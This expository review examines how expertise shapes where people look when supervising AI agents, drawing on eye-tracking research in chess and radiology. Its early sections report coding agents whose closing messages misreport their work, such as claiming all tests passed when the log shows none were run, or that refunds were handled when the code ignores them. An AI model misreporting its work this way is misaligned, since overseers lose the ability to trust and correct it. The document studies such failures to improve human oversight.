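# How expertise changes where people look when they supervise AI agents

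## What an overseer sees, and what it means to look

Human oversight of AI agents means noticing and correcting their mistakes, and the overseer is the person responsible for catching them. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and acts by itself towards a given goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adds that an agent uses tools and interacts with its environment, which excludes software that only completes the line a programmer is typing.

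*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that long-running agents can do more than their users can follow. Overseers therefore have to choose where to look. Psychologists have spent decades recording the eye movements of chess players, radiologists and pilots to learn how experience changes where they look. Researchers know far less about people who supervise agents. Most studies of these supervisors so far concern programmers, who use agents heavily and whose results researchers can test.

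Suppose a company asks a coding agent to change its billing program so that each customer's balance accounts for refunds. *TrajMark* (2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The agent observes the state of the files, gets the next decision from a language model, runs a tool and records what happened. It repeats this loop 200 times, then reports in a short message that balances now include refunds and all tests pass. The first claim is false. The new code ignores refunds instead of subtracting them, and the tests pass because none of them includes a refund.

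This is a silent defect, a fault that produces no failed test, error message or other outward sign. A fault that does produce one is a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the same error in a small billing exercise to see whether volunteers would find it. A known fault planted for this purpose is called a seeded fault.

A job of 200 actions is long but not extreme. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found a median of 59 actions. One run in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of coding agents, took more than 1,000.

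### What the trace contains

The trace is the record an overseer can read of the agent's plans, actions, stated reasoning and outputs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three records within it: the plan, in which the agent sets out what it will do; the log of the actions it took; and the self-report, its closing message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software writes the log as each action happens. The log is therefore more trustworthy than the self-report, which is the record people tend to read.

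The report also leaves out most of what the agent did. A typical report contained four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. At that rate, the billing agent's message would mention about 18 of its 200 actions. It would probably mention fewer, because the reports that covered a larger share of actions mostly described short logs. Some claims had no support in the log. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed no test run, only text searches through the test files.

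Showing people more of the trace does not obviously help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. They found that a full list of steps overwhelmed people, while a summary could hide the step that went wrong. A line in the trace can also be false. One participant, ordering food through the agent, read that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

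### Four points at which a person can supervise

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and identified four points of supervision:

- **Setting limits**, before the job starts. The billing agent may not touch the live customer database.
- **Agreeing a plan.** An overseer who writes "subtract refunds from the balance" into the plan may prevent the fault altogether.
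- **Watching it run**, with the option of pausing or stopping it.
- **Reviewing the result**, by reading the changed code, running tests, or both.

The developers talked most about review and rarely watched an agent live. But those interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and the developers were mostly handing over small jobs that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from 12 regular users of coding agents. Most said they reviewed the work afterwards, and others said they followed the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

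*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means gathering evidence about what the system is doing. It can fail because the evidence is unavailable, because the overseer doesn't notice it, or because the overseer misinterprets it. In the billing job, the faulty line has to appear on the screen, and the overseer has to notice it and realise that a refund should lower the balance.

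Intervention is acting on that judgement, and it needs both a person with the authority and skill to act and an action that works. The second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent that had gone astray did not work, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Doing that at action 150 of 200 means losing most of the work, so an overseer may reasonably hesitate to do it on a mere suspicion.

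### Three ways of looking

Exhaustive checking means inspecting every action, or every part of the output, with roughly equal care. The billing overseer reads all 200 log entries and every changed line, and gives a renamed variable as much thought as the refund rule. One developer in the interviews came close to this for code that had to fit into a larger system: "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

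Selective looking means examining some parts of the agent's work and skipping others, based on a judgement of where faults are likely or would be serious. Here the overseer goes straight to the function that computes balances, checks which cases the tests cover, and ignores the dozens of entries in which the agent only opened a file. The definition has to include judgement because someone who skips the same entries out of boredom leaves the same record.

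In anomaly-driven intervention, the overseer lets the agent run and steps in when something unexpected happens. The billing overseer does other work until a ten-minute job has taken forty minutes, or until the agent starts editing the login page. Several of the interviewed developers worked this way, treating an unusually long run or an unusual number of turns as a sign that the agent had gone off track.

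Few people keep to one of these. Which one they use depends a lot on the task. For example, a developer building a throwaway demo was content to let the agent "just run wild". A difference between two overseers may therefore come from their tasks, so a fair comparison has to give them both the same task.

### Strange is not the same as wrong

Waiting for anomalies is unreliable because some faults look normal and some odd-looking actions are harmless. The line that drops refunds looks like every other line around it. The billing agent might also delete a test database and rebuild it, which looks alarming but does no harm.

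Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far each agent departed from its stated plan and checked whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Departures from the plan did not predict these changes (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, so an overseer who stopped the agent at every departure would interrupt it constantly and learn little. Later changes are a rough measure of faults, since developers also rewrite code for taste and leave undiscovered faults in place. Still, the result is evidence against treating a departure from the plan as a warning sign.

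In *TinyMonOS* (2026), an agent wrote an entire operating system, and 45 of the 113 defects in it produced no error message. Not all 45 were silent defects as defined above, because some were frozen programs or garbled pictures, which anyone looking at the screen would notice. Others were wrong output or corrupted data, which a person finds only by knowing what the right answer should have been.

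### How researchers measure looking

Human vision is sharp only in a small central patch, so people move their eyes several times a second to bring new things into it. These rapid movements are called saccades, and the brain suppresses new visual information while they happen. A fixation is a pause between saccades that is long enough to take something in. Studies set different minimum lengths for a fixation. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, required more than 200 milliseconds, while *Depressive symptoms and visual attention to others' eyes in healthy individuals* accepted 100. A pause of 150 milliseconds would count as a fixation only in the second study, so raw counts do not compare well across studies.

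Researchers then mark out areas of interest, the regions of the display where they will count looks. In the billing job, one area might be the six lines that handle refunds. Most studies of agents don't use an eye tracker and rely on software logs instead.

| Measure | What it records in the billing job | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation | How soon the eyes reach the refund lines | Whether the overseer sought them out or they sat at the top of the screen |
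| Dwell time | Total time the eyes spend there | Whether the time went on understanding or on confusion |
| Return visits | How often the eyes come back | Whether the overseer was suspicious or had lost their place |
| Saccade length | Short jumps suggest close reading, long ones skimming | Whether the reader understood the code |
| Files opened | The refund code was on the screen | Whether anyone read it |
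| Approvals | The overseer clicked "accept", and how quickly | Whether they knew what they were accepting |
| Interruptions | The overseer stopped or redirected the agent | Whether there was a fault |
| Pauses | The typing stopped | Whether the overseer was thinking, waiting or out of the room |

Interruptions need particular care to interpret. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. Its corrections include messages in which the user supplies missing information, and some of these fix the user's own request.

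Gaze is an indirect measure of thought, though it seems closer to thought than a click does. Readers can still be working on one word after their eyes have moved to the next. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024) recount how this led reading researchers to relax their old assumption that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. People also take in things at the edge of their vision without looking directly at them.

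Gaze data alone reveals little about how well programmers review code. Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners review human-written code, some of it labelled "AI-generated". Reviewers fixated longer on the labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their saccades stayed the same length. The researchers had seeded the code with faults but did not score who found them, so the reviewers may or may not have found more faults in the extra time.

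Dissanayake and colleagues compared volunteers' gaze in tasks where they fixed a silent defect with their gaze in tasks where they did not. Across all volunteers, fixations were less frequent when the defect was fixed (147 a minute against 167), but among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, they were more frequent. These rates cover the whole task, so they are little evidence of whether time spent looking at the faulty lines would distinguish the outcomes better. People went without typing for 62.2% of the time when they fixed the defect and 42.5% when they did not. Stopping to think may help people find faults, or people who have already found a fault may stop to work out the repair.

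People can look at a fault without recognising it, whichever instrument records where they look. A good check on the billing program, for example, is to enter a charge of 50 dollars and a refund of the same amount. The balance should be zero, but the faulty program gives 50. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, the volunteers produced evidence like this that could expose the error. In five of those 35, they did not see what the evidence meant, though an eye tracker would have recorded them looking at it.

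### Three kinds of expertise

Recognition depends on what the overseer knows, and "an expert" could know several different things. Imagine three people reviewing the billing job.

The first overseer has written billing software for fifteen years but has never used an agent. She has subject expertise, which is knowledge of the field the agent is working in. She would immediately see that the refund line is wrong if she read it, but she trusts the agent's closing message and doesn't read the code.

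The second is a product manager who has agent familiarity, having run this agent every day for a year. He knows it drifts in long sessions and sometimes reports tests it never ran, so he looks for the test run in the log and finds it. He cannot read the code, and the job looks finished to him.

The third tests medical devices for a living and knows neither billing nor agents. She does have checking skill, the ability to choose and interpret checks that would expose a fault. She looks for cases the tests leave out, notices that none includes a refund, and tries one, but she has to ask someone what the balance should be.

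Real people have these in mixtures, and the last case suggests why, since a check is hard to interpret without some knowledge of the subject. But a person can still have one without another. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had checked exhaustively but lacked subject expertise, and admitted to being no judge of Go.

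Years of experience are not the same as measured performance. Khojah and colleagues report that their reviewers averaged seven years in the industry, but give no score for faults found. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not ask for years of agent use, because the technology was too new, and let people describe themselves as "somewhat" or "very" experienced. Dissanayake and colleagues also relied on self-ratings, but then recorded whether each person fixed the seeded fault. Of the three designs, only this one can show whether more experienced people perform better. Defining an expert as someone who catches more faults would not help, because experts would then catch more by definition.

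Treating experience and performance separately raises two questions. Do experienced overseers look differently, shifting from checking everything towards checking selectively and intervening when they notice an anomaly? And do they catch more of the faults present?

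## Chess: what skilled players look at, and why

Chess is well suited to studying how knowledge changes where people look, because ratings let researchers choose experts by performance rather than by years of experience or self-reports. A player's rating rises and falls with results against other rated players. On the Canadian scale, the average rating is about 1600, with a standard deviation of about 200.

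### Memory for real and scrambled boards

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that strong players differ from weaker ones more in what they perceive and remember than in how far they think ahead. After seeing a position for a few seconds, masters could rebuild it from memory much more accurately than weaker players. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the experiment and added boards with randomly placed pieces, on which masters did little better than other players, as Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) recount in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*.

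The scrambled boards show that masters don't simply have better memories. A later study supports this: children who played chess well remembered more of the chess positions than adult novices did, but the adults remembered more digits.

Chase and Simon explained the masters' advantage by chunking. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a player recognises as a single unit. A master sees a king in the corner behind three pawns, with a rook beside it, as one chunk, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. An early estimate was that experts know 50,000 to 100,000 chunks, and later researchers added larger structures, called templates, to the theory. Scrambling a board breaks up most chunks, but a few survive by chance, which probably explains why later work found a very small advantage for stronger players even on random boards.

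Chunks also help players choose a move, because a familiar pattern brings to mind moves that suit it. A grandmaster may consider only a hundred or so possible positions in a few minutes of thought, while the chess programs of 2001 went through millions. Grandmasters still find excellent moves, and they choose which positions to examine largely by recognizing familiar patterns.

### How much a player takes in at one fixation

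The memory experiments don't show whether experts also see more while they are looking at the board. To find out, Reingold and colleagues tested 8 experts with an average rating of 2278, 8 intermediate players averaging 1483, and 16 novices who hardly ever played. Each person saw a board of 20 pieces that alternated every second with a copy in which one piece had changed into another, and had to find the changing piece. A brief blank screen between the two boards made the change hard to spot. The task required no knowledge of chess.

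The researchers then used an eye tracker to limit what each person could see. Pieces near the point of gaze looked normal, grey blobs replaced the rest, and this clear window moved with the eyes. The researchers enlarged the window if the person was slower than they had been without it, and shrank it if they were faster. After twelve rounds, the window was close to the smallest size that did not slow the person down. Reingold and colleagues called this the visual span.

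According to *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception* (Bertram, Helle and colleagues, 2013), chess experts viewing real positions could use information from about 25 of the 64 squares at a time, compared with about 10 for novices and intermediates. On scrambled positions, experts could take in no more squares than the others. The scrambled boards had the same squares occupied and differed only in which piece stood on each, so better eyesight cannot explain the difference. Experts were using their knowledge of how pieces go together to identify some that they were not looking at directly.

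A second experiment recorded the eye movements of 10 experts, 10 intermediates and 20 novices. Players saw a three-by-three board with a king and one or two pieces that might be attacking it, and had to decide whether the king was in check (under attack). Every trial began with the player looking at the empty centre square.

Experts answered in 861 milliseconds on average and novices in 1,207, and experts made fewer errors. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations, and more of these fell on the empty squares between pieces. Both effects were stronger when the board showed the usual chess symbols than when it showed letters such as K and Q, which again suggests that they come from experience with chess.

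Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011), in *It Takes Two*, found a similar pattern with eight experts (average international rating 2130) and eight hobby players. The players had to tell a rook from a knight, or say whether the piece gave check, on another three-by-three board. In a control task, they had to tell a square from a diamond. The hobby players tended to look straight at the chess pieces, while the experts looked beside them, mostly at the centre of the board. The two groups looked in much the same places when shown the plain shapes.

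This evidence is weaker than it looks. Technical problems left usable gaze data from only four experts and seven novices, and the gap was not significantly wider for chess than for shapes. A cross had also drawn everyone's eyes to the centre before each trial, so the experts may have stayed there partly because they had no reason to move. Reingold and colleagues excluded that first fixation from their own analysis and still found that experts looked less at the pieces. The finding probably holds, but mainly because of their experiment.

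Choosing a move on a full board is closer to real play than deciding whether a king is in check, which takes about a second. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues asked players to choose a move in five positions. Their sample was 12 experts and 12 intermediates, according to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*. The experts chose better moves in less time, with fewer fixations and longer saccades.

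Novices can also be selective about where they look. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) made two versions of each chess problem that differed only in whether one piece was a bishop or a knight. This change reversed which regions of the board mattered for the best move. Both experts and novices spent more time looking at the regions that mattered, so this preference alone does not show that someone is an expert.

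### Three theories of expert gaze

Psychologists have three main theories of why experts look differently, and each grew out of work well beyond chess.

People can hold only a small number of things in mind at once. According to the theory of long-term working memory, experts get around this limit by storing what they see in long-term memory in a form they can retrieve almost immediately. They should therefore need less time at each point where their eyes stop.

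According to the information-reduction hypothesis, people learn with practice which parts of a scene don't help with the task, and they stop looking at them. They can then spend longer on the parts that do help.

According to the holistic model, an expert takes in the whole scene in the first glance, notices roughly where something is unusual or important, and then looks there for detail. To do this, the expert has to get useful information from outside the small central patch of sharp vision.

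| Theory | Number of fixations | Length of fixations | Place of fixations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term working memory | Fewer overall | Shorter everywhere | No particular prediction |
| Information reduction | More on relevant areas, fewer on irrelevant ones | Longer on relevant areas, shorter on irrelevant ones | Concentrated on what matters for the task |
| Holistic model | No particular prediction | No particular prediction | Early arrival at relevant areas, by longer saccades |

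The theories are compatible, since someone could retrieve information quickly, ignore what is irrelevant and also see more at a glance. But some experiments fit one theory better than another. The holistic model predicts the large visual span of chess experts. The theory of long-term working memory fits the results of the check task less well, because fixations averaged 274 milliseconds for experts and 281 for novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

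Information reduction is harder to judge, because the same eye movements can count for or against the theory depending on which areas of the board the researcher treats as relevant. If the pieces are the relevant areas, the experts in the check task looked at them too little to fit the theory. A defender of the theory could reply that the relation between two pieces is what matters, and that the empty square between them is a good place to see it from.

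### What the pooled studies found

Studies of expert gaze are small, with 11 experts and 12 novices on average, so chance can easily produce contradictory results. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, therefore pooled 296 results from 73 sets of data. These covered 819 experts, 187 intermediates and 893 novices in fields such as sport, medicine and driving. (They filed chess under one-on-one sports, next to boxing.)

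They expressed each difference between experts and novices as a correlation. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means experts had more of whatever the researchers measured.

| Measure | Correlation with expertise | Sets of data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations on relevant areas | 0.53 | 8 |
| Number of fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.31 | 3 |
| Length of fixations on relevant areas | 0.27 | 15 |
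| Length of fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.43 | 8 |
| Time before first looking at a relevant area | −0.31 | 7 |
| Length of saccades | 0.30 | 8 |
| Number of fixations overall | −0.04 | 43 |
| Average length of fixations overall | −0.09 | 44 |
| Accuracy at the task | 0.45 | 46 |

Experts were more accurate than novices and looked more at relevant areas, but they made about as many fixations, and these lasted about as long. Based on squared correlations, expertise is associated with about 28% of the variation in fixations on relevant areas and less than 1% of the variation in average fixation length.

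Gegenfurtner and colleagues concluded that the results support all three theories. That seems generous for long-term working memory, because its only support is the −0.09 for fixation length. Their 99% interval for that number is −0.11 to −0.07, but they appear to have calculated it from the number of people (1,165), even though results varied a lot between studies. Using the 44 sets of data instead gives roughly −0.20 to 0.02, so there may be no difference. The same recalculation for the number of fixations on relevant areas gives roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so that finding is much safer.

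*The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance* (Brams, Ziv and colleagues, 2019) later reviewed 73 studies: 36 in sport, 19 in medicine and 18 in other fields, including chess. Information reduction had the most support overall. In sport, experts looked more often or for longer at relevant areas in 25 of the 31 studies that measured this.

In medicine, only 6 of 13 studies showed that pattern. Brams and colleagues thought the holistic model fitted better, mainly because medical experts looked at the relevant area sooner in five of six studies. The holistic model also predicts longer saccades, but medical experts made longer saccades in only one of six studies and shorter ones in three. The reviewers concluded that "there is not one theory that fits all domains of expertise".

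Even within chess, whether experts make longer or shorter saccades than less skilled players can depend on the task. The review lists Reingold and colleagues' experts as making longer saccades, but the original paper reports shorter ones in the check task, 2.98 degrees of visual angle against 3.62 for novices. On the full board used by Charness and colleagues, experts made longer saccades than intermediates. A likely reason is that experts can read a tiny board from the middle, but on a full board they take in a whole group of pieces at once and can jump straight to the next group.

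Both reviews compare different people at different levels, so they are weak evidence of how any one person changes with practice. That change may not be steady. In the 2011 meta-analysis, intermediates were clearly more accurate than novices, but their saccades were slightly shorter than novices', while experts' were longer. The result for intermediates' saccades comes from only three small data sets, so it may be due to chance. Gegenfurtner and colleagues suggest that people first learn what to ignore and later develop a wider visual span.

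### Why average fixation length does not identify an expert

Average fixation length over the whole display can hide an important difference between experts and novices. Suppose an expert makes ten fixations of 400 milliseconds on the relevant part of a board and ten of 200 milliseconds elsewhere, while a novice makes twenty fixations of 300 milliseconds, spread evenly over the board. Both average 300 milliseconds, but the expert has spent two thirds of the time on the relevant part and the novice may have spent very little there. In the pooled results, too, experts' fixations were longer than novices' on relevant areas, shorter on irrelevant areas and almost the same length overall.

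The direction of the difference also depends on the activity. Bertram and colleagues describe research in which sports experts made fewer and longer fixations than novices when watching moving scenes. Experienced drivers had longer fixations than novices on quiet rural roads, but on a busy dual carriageway they made more and shorter fixations. The novices did not adapt in this way. Measuring only one of the two roads would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether experts look for longer, depending on which road was chosen.

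*A meta-analysis on the effect of expertise on eye movements* pooled 12 studies of people reading music and found that expert musicians had clearly shorter fixations on average, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. This difference may appear in music reading and not in chess because musicians need to read nearly every note.

### The cost of a familiar solution

A player who quickly recognizes a good move may miss a better one elsewhere on the board. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set, when a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one. *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) studied this effect by recording the eye movements of expert and novice players as they solved chess problems.

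Greater knowledge could make a chess player more or less likely to get stuck on a standard solution. A stronger player knows more standard solutions to get stuck on, but is also better at seeing why one falls short. Radiologists searching a scan for one kind of abnormality face a related risk of missing something they did not expect.

When a player misses the better move, gaze data can show whether they never looked near it or looked at the right squares without recognising what those squares made possible. Prompting the player to look elsewhere would probably help only in the first case.

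## Radiology: finding rare faults in images

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, can miss a tumour in the same two ways, by never looking at it or by looking at it without recognising it. Researchers have used eye trackers to tell these errors apart since the 1970s. Reading scans is more like supervising AI agents than playing chess is, because radiologists look for faults in images that are mostly normal, and often nothing is wrong.

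Radiologists often miss abnormalities. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) puts the error rate at about 33% for images that contain an abnormality, and reports that it has not improved in seventy years. In everyday practice, which includes normal images, the rate is about 4%. Including normal images can explain the lower rate. If one image in ten is abnormal, and a radiologist gets a third of those wrong and every normal one right, the overall error rate is about 3%.

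### From first impression to decision

Calvin Nodine and Harold Kundel proposed in 1978 that radiologists search a chest X-ray in three phases when looking for lung nodules, small growths that may be an early sign of cancer. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) describes these phases. The radiologist first compares the whole image at a glance with her mental map of normal anatomy, and her eyes then go to the places that differ from it. These two phases are also part of the holistic model. Finally, she decides whether each place shows an abnormality, often after a long look or several short ones.

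The evidence for the first phase comes from showing images too briefly for the eyes to move. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. The radiologists classified about 70% correctly, and were almost perfect when they had unlimited time (recounted in Wu and Wolfe, 2019, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*). But the abnormalities were large or diffuse, so the result is weak evidence about small nodules.

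A first impression may also reveal that something is wrong without revealing where. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for a quarter of a second to two seconds. The radiologists told normal from abnormal better than chance, but did no better than chance at marking the suspicious spot. They even beat chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. An impression like this cannot guide the eyes to a tumour, which it would have to do for the model to be right.

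*The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) discusses another result that doesn't fit the model. In one experiment, readers glimpsed the whole image before searching it through a small window that moved with their eyes. The glimpse did not give experts the advantage that the model predicts. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts may use their overall impression throughout the search, not only at the start. If so, the model could still be right, but it would be harder to test.

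Trainees seem to begin with the details. In a study of five radiologists, the most experienced described taking in the whole image before examining parts of it. The least experienced described working through small areas one after another, and his eye movements matched his description. Beginners also look at whatever stands out. On a chest X-ray, they spend a lot of time on the heart, which rarely matters much, while experts spend more of their time on the lungs.

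This skill is narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and experience with chest X-rays does not transfer directly to mammograms.

### Which differences replicate

Van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed 22 eye-tracking studies with 526 participants in total. Their counts below include only statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Experts compared with less experienced readers |
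|---|---|
| Total search time | Shorter in 10 studies |
| Time to first fixation on the abnormality | Shorter in 6 |
| Number of fixations | Fewer in 4 |
| Length of saccades | Longer in 2, shorter in 1 |
| Share of the image covered | Smaller in 2, larger in 2 |
| Time spent looking at the abnormality | Longer in 3, shorter in 3 |

Experts and novices differ most reliably in speed. Experts took between 4 and 45 seconds per image, depending on the task, and novices took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, though three studies found no significant difference in viewing time. Experts usually looked at the abnormality within 2 seconds in mammograms and CT scans and within about 3 seconds in chest and bone X-rays, but took up to 5 seconds when a fracture was hard to see. Novices typically took 1.5 to 2 times as long to find the abnormality, and up to 4.5 times as long when it was subtle or the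 second one in the image.

Experts also make fewer fixations on single images and on heart tracings. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) reports that novices made about 2,800 fixations per ten tracings and experts about 1,400. But the pattern can reverse in CT (computed tomography), which produces a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. In a lung study that Diagnostic Imaging reported, radiologists averaged 376 saccades and medical students 215. The radiologists scrolled through the slices much more, and they made fewer saccades per slice than the students (0.46 against 0.62).

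Coverage depends on the type of scan too. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, divided chest X-rays into 49 squares and counted how many squares each person looked at. On the five normal images they analysed, students covered 62.9% of the squares in 39.5 seconds, trainee radiologists 57.5% in 27.7 seconds, and qualified radiologists 49.6% in 18.4 seconds. The qualified radiologists still correctly called more of the images normal than the students did (91.1% against 74.6%), although this difference could be due to chance.

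In a lung CT study by Drew and colleagues, by contrast, the radiologists who covered more of the lung found more nodules. These "drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, whereas "scanners" looked all over one slice before moving to the next. Drillers also read more chest scans in their normal work, about 45 a week against 20, so their advantage may come from practice rather than the method. Wu and Wolfe think there is too little evidence to recommend either method.

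Two of the inconsistent results have likely explanations. Experts spend less time than novices on an abnormality when they only have to detect it, and more time when they also have to say what it is. In the one study with shorter saccades, Bertram and colleagues asked people to find enlarged lymph nodes, which tend to lie close together, in abdominal CT scans played as video. The participants were 7 radiologists, 9 radiographers (who produce scans but do not diagnose from them) and 22 psychology students. When enlarged nodes appeared, the radiologists adapted their search by looking at the relevant areas more often and shortening their saccades further.

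Most of these studies define an expert by job title or years of experience, so they show how senior radiologists examine images, but not necessarily how the most accurate ones do.

### Three kinds of miss

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of people searching chest X-rays for nodules and sorted the misses into three kinds.

| Kind of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
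|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never landed on the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Landed on it briefly and moved on | 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed on it for a long time or kept returning | 45% |

Looking at more of the image can prevent only search errors. In the other 70% of cases, the readers had already looked at the nodule, so looking again would not by itself tell them what it was. Full coverage could prevent at most 30% of the misses, because some readers who were made to look at the nodule would still fail to recognise it. Preventing recognition errors requires better knowledge of what abnormalities look like, and preventing decision errors requires better judgement about which suspicious spots to report.

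The boundaries between these categories are partly arbitrary. Researchers classify a miss as a decision error rather than a recognition error if the reader looked at the spot for longer than a set time, which ranges from half a second to one second depending on the type of image. They infer from a long look that the reader considered the spot and dismissed it, but the reader might instead have been confused. Researchers must also choose how close the eyes have to come for a look to count. If they draw a wider circle around each fixation, they will find fewer search errors.

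This may be one reason why the published shares vary. Wu and Wolfe write that various studies have found proportions similar to those of 1978. But *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) lists only two readers for the 1978 study and reports later work in which readers rarely missed a nodule without looking at it. When they looked at a nodule but still missed it, they looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

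Search errors are probably a bigger problem in CT, where there is far more to look at. Rubin and colleagues tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists searching lung scans that contained 157 nodules. On average they searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue, according to Diagnostic Imaging, yet the number of nodules their gaze passed near ranged from 86 to 143. Experience had presumably taught them where nodules are likely to be. One radiologist recognised 47 of the 100 nodules their gaze passed near, missing the other 53 as well as the 57 they never looked near. Another recognised 103 of 124. Searching more of the lung could have helped both, but the first would have gained at least as much from better recognition.

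Gaze data can also help readers catch abnormalities that they looked at but did not report. Readers make most of their correct "nothing here" decisions within a second, so a long look at a spot they do not report is a warning sign. When Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed readers where they had lingered and let them read the image again, performance improved by 16%. Such feedback has been less successful in other search tasks.

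Readers cannot easily provide this feedback themselves, because people remember very little about where they have looked. Võ and colleagues showed people a scene for three seconds, then asked them to click on 12 places where they had looked. The participants did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A radiologist's belief that she checked the whole image is therefore weak evidence that she did.

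### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether radiologists would notice something they were not looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, spread over five of the scan's 239 slices.

Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla, and more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. They spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices that showed it and about a third of a second on the gorilla. Most of these misses therefore look like recognition errors. According to Wu and Wolfe, this happens because people searching for small, round, white things direct their attention to those features, which the gorilla lacked.

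Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training. The untrained group found fewer nodules than the radiologists, and none of them saw the gorilla. The difference between 4 out of 24 radiologists and 0 out of 25 untrained people is weak evidence that expertise helps. If both groups had been equally likely to notice the gorilla, all four people who noticed it would still have been radiologists about one time in twenty. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also conclude that the experiment is not enough to settle whether expertise helps.

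Pooling more studies also leaves it unclear whether experts are better at noticing the unexpected. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples with 1,153 people, including police officers, basketball players and paramedics. In these samples, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected thing. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so the true effect of expertise could be a sizeable advantage or a small disadvantage.

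Individual studies disagree on whether experts notice unexpected things more often than novices. Experienced police officers were more likely than trainees to notice a gun on a car's dashboard. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head moving, compared with only 42% of the anaesthetists. Skilled people may have more attention to spare for surprises, or they may have learned to ignore whatever does not usually matter.

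Williams and colleagues used real abnormalities to answer the objection that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so radiologists lose nothing by being unprepared for one. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 did not report the breast mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. More people may have missed the mass because it lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week predicted who would notice the abnormalities.

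Selective looking has a serious limit. Experts find what they are looking for faster and more often than novices do, but there is little evidence that they are better at noticing kinds of faults they are not looking for.

### Rare abnormalities and second abnormalities

People also miss things they know might appear, and they miss a larger share when those things are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. For example, a radiologist would miss a larger share of cancers if one image in 200 contained a cancer than if one in two did, even if the cancers were equally easy to see.

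There are two plausible reasons. Someone who has just seen a hundred normal images may stop searching sooner, which would produce more search errors, or may want stronger evidence before reporting anything, which would produce more decision errors.

Eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays offer only limited support. Van De Luecht and Reed report that radiologists who expected many abnormalities took 2.32 seconds longer to decide but were no more accurate. However, these studies tested the effect of expectations, and expecting few abnormalities may affect a reader less than viewing a long run of normal images.

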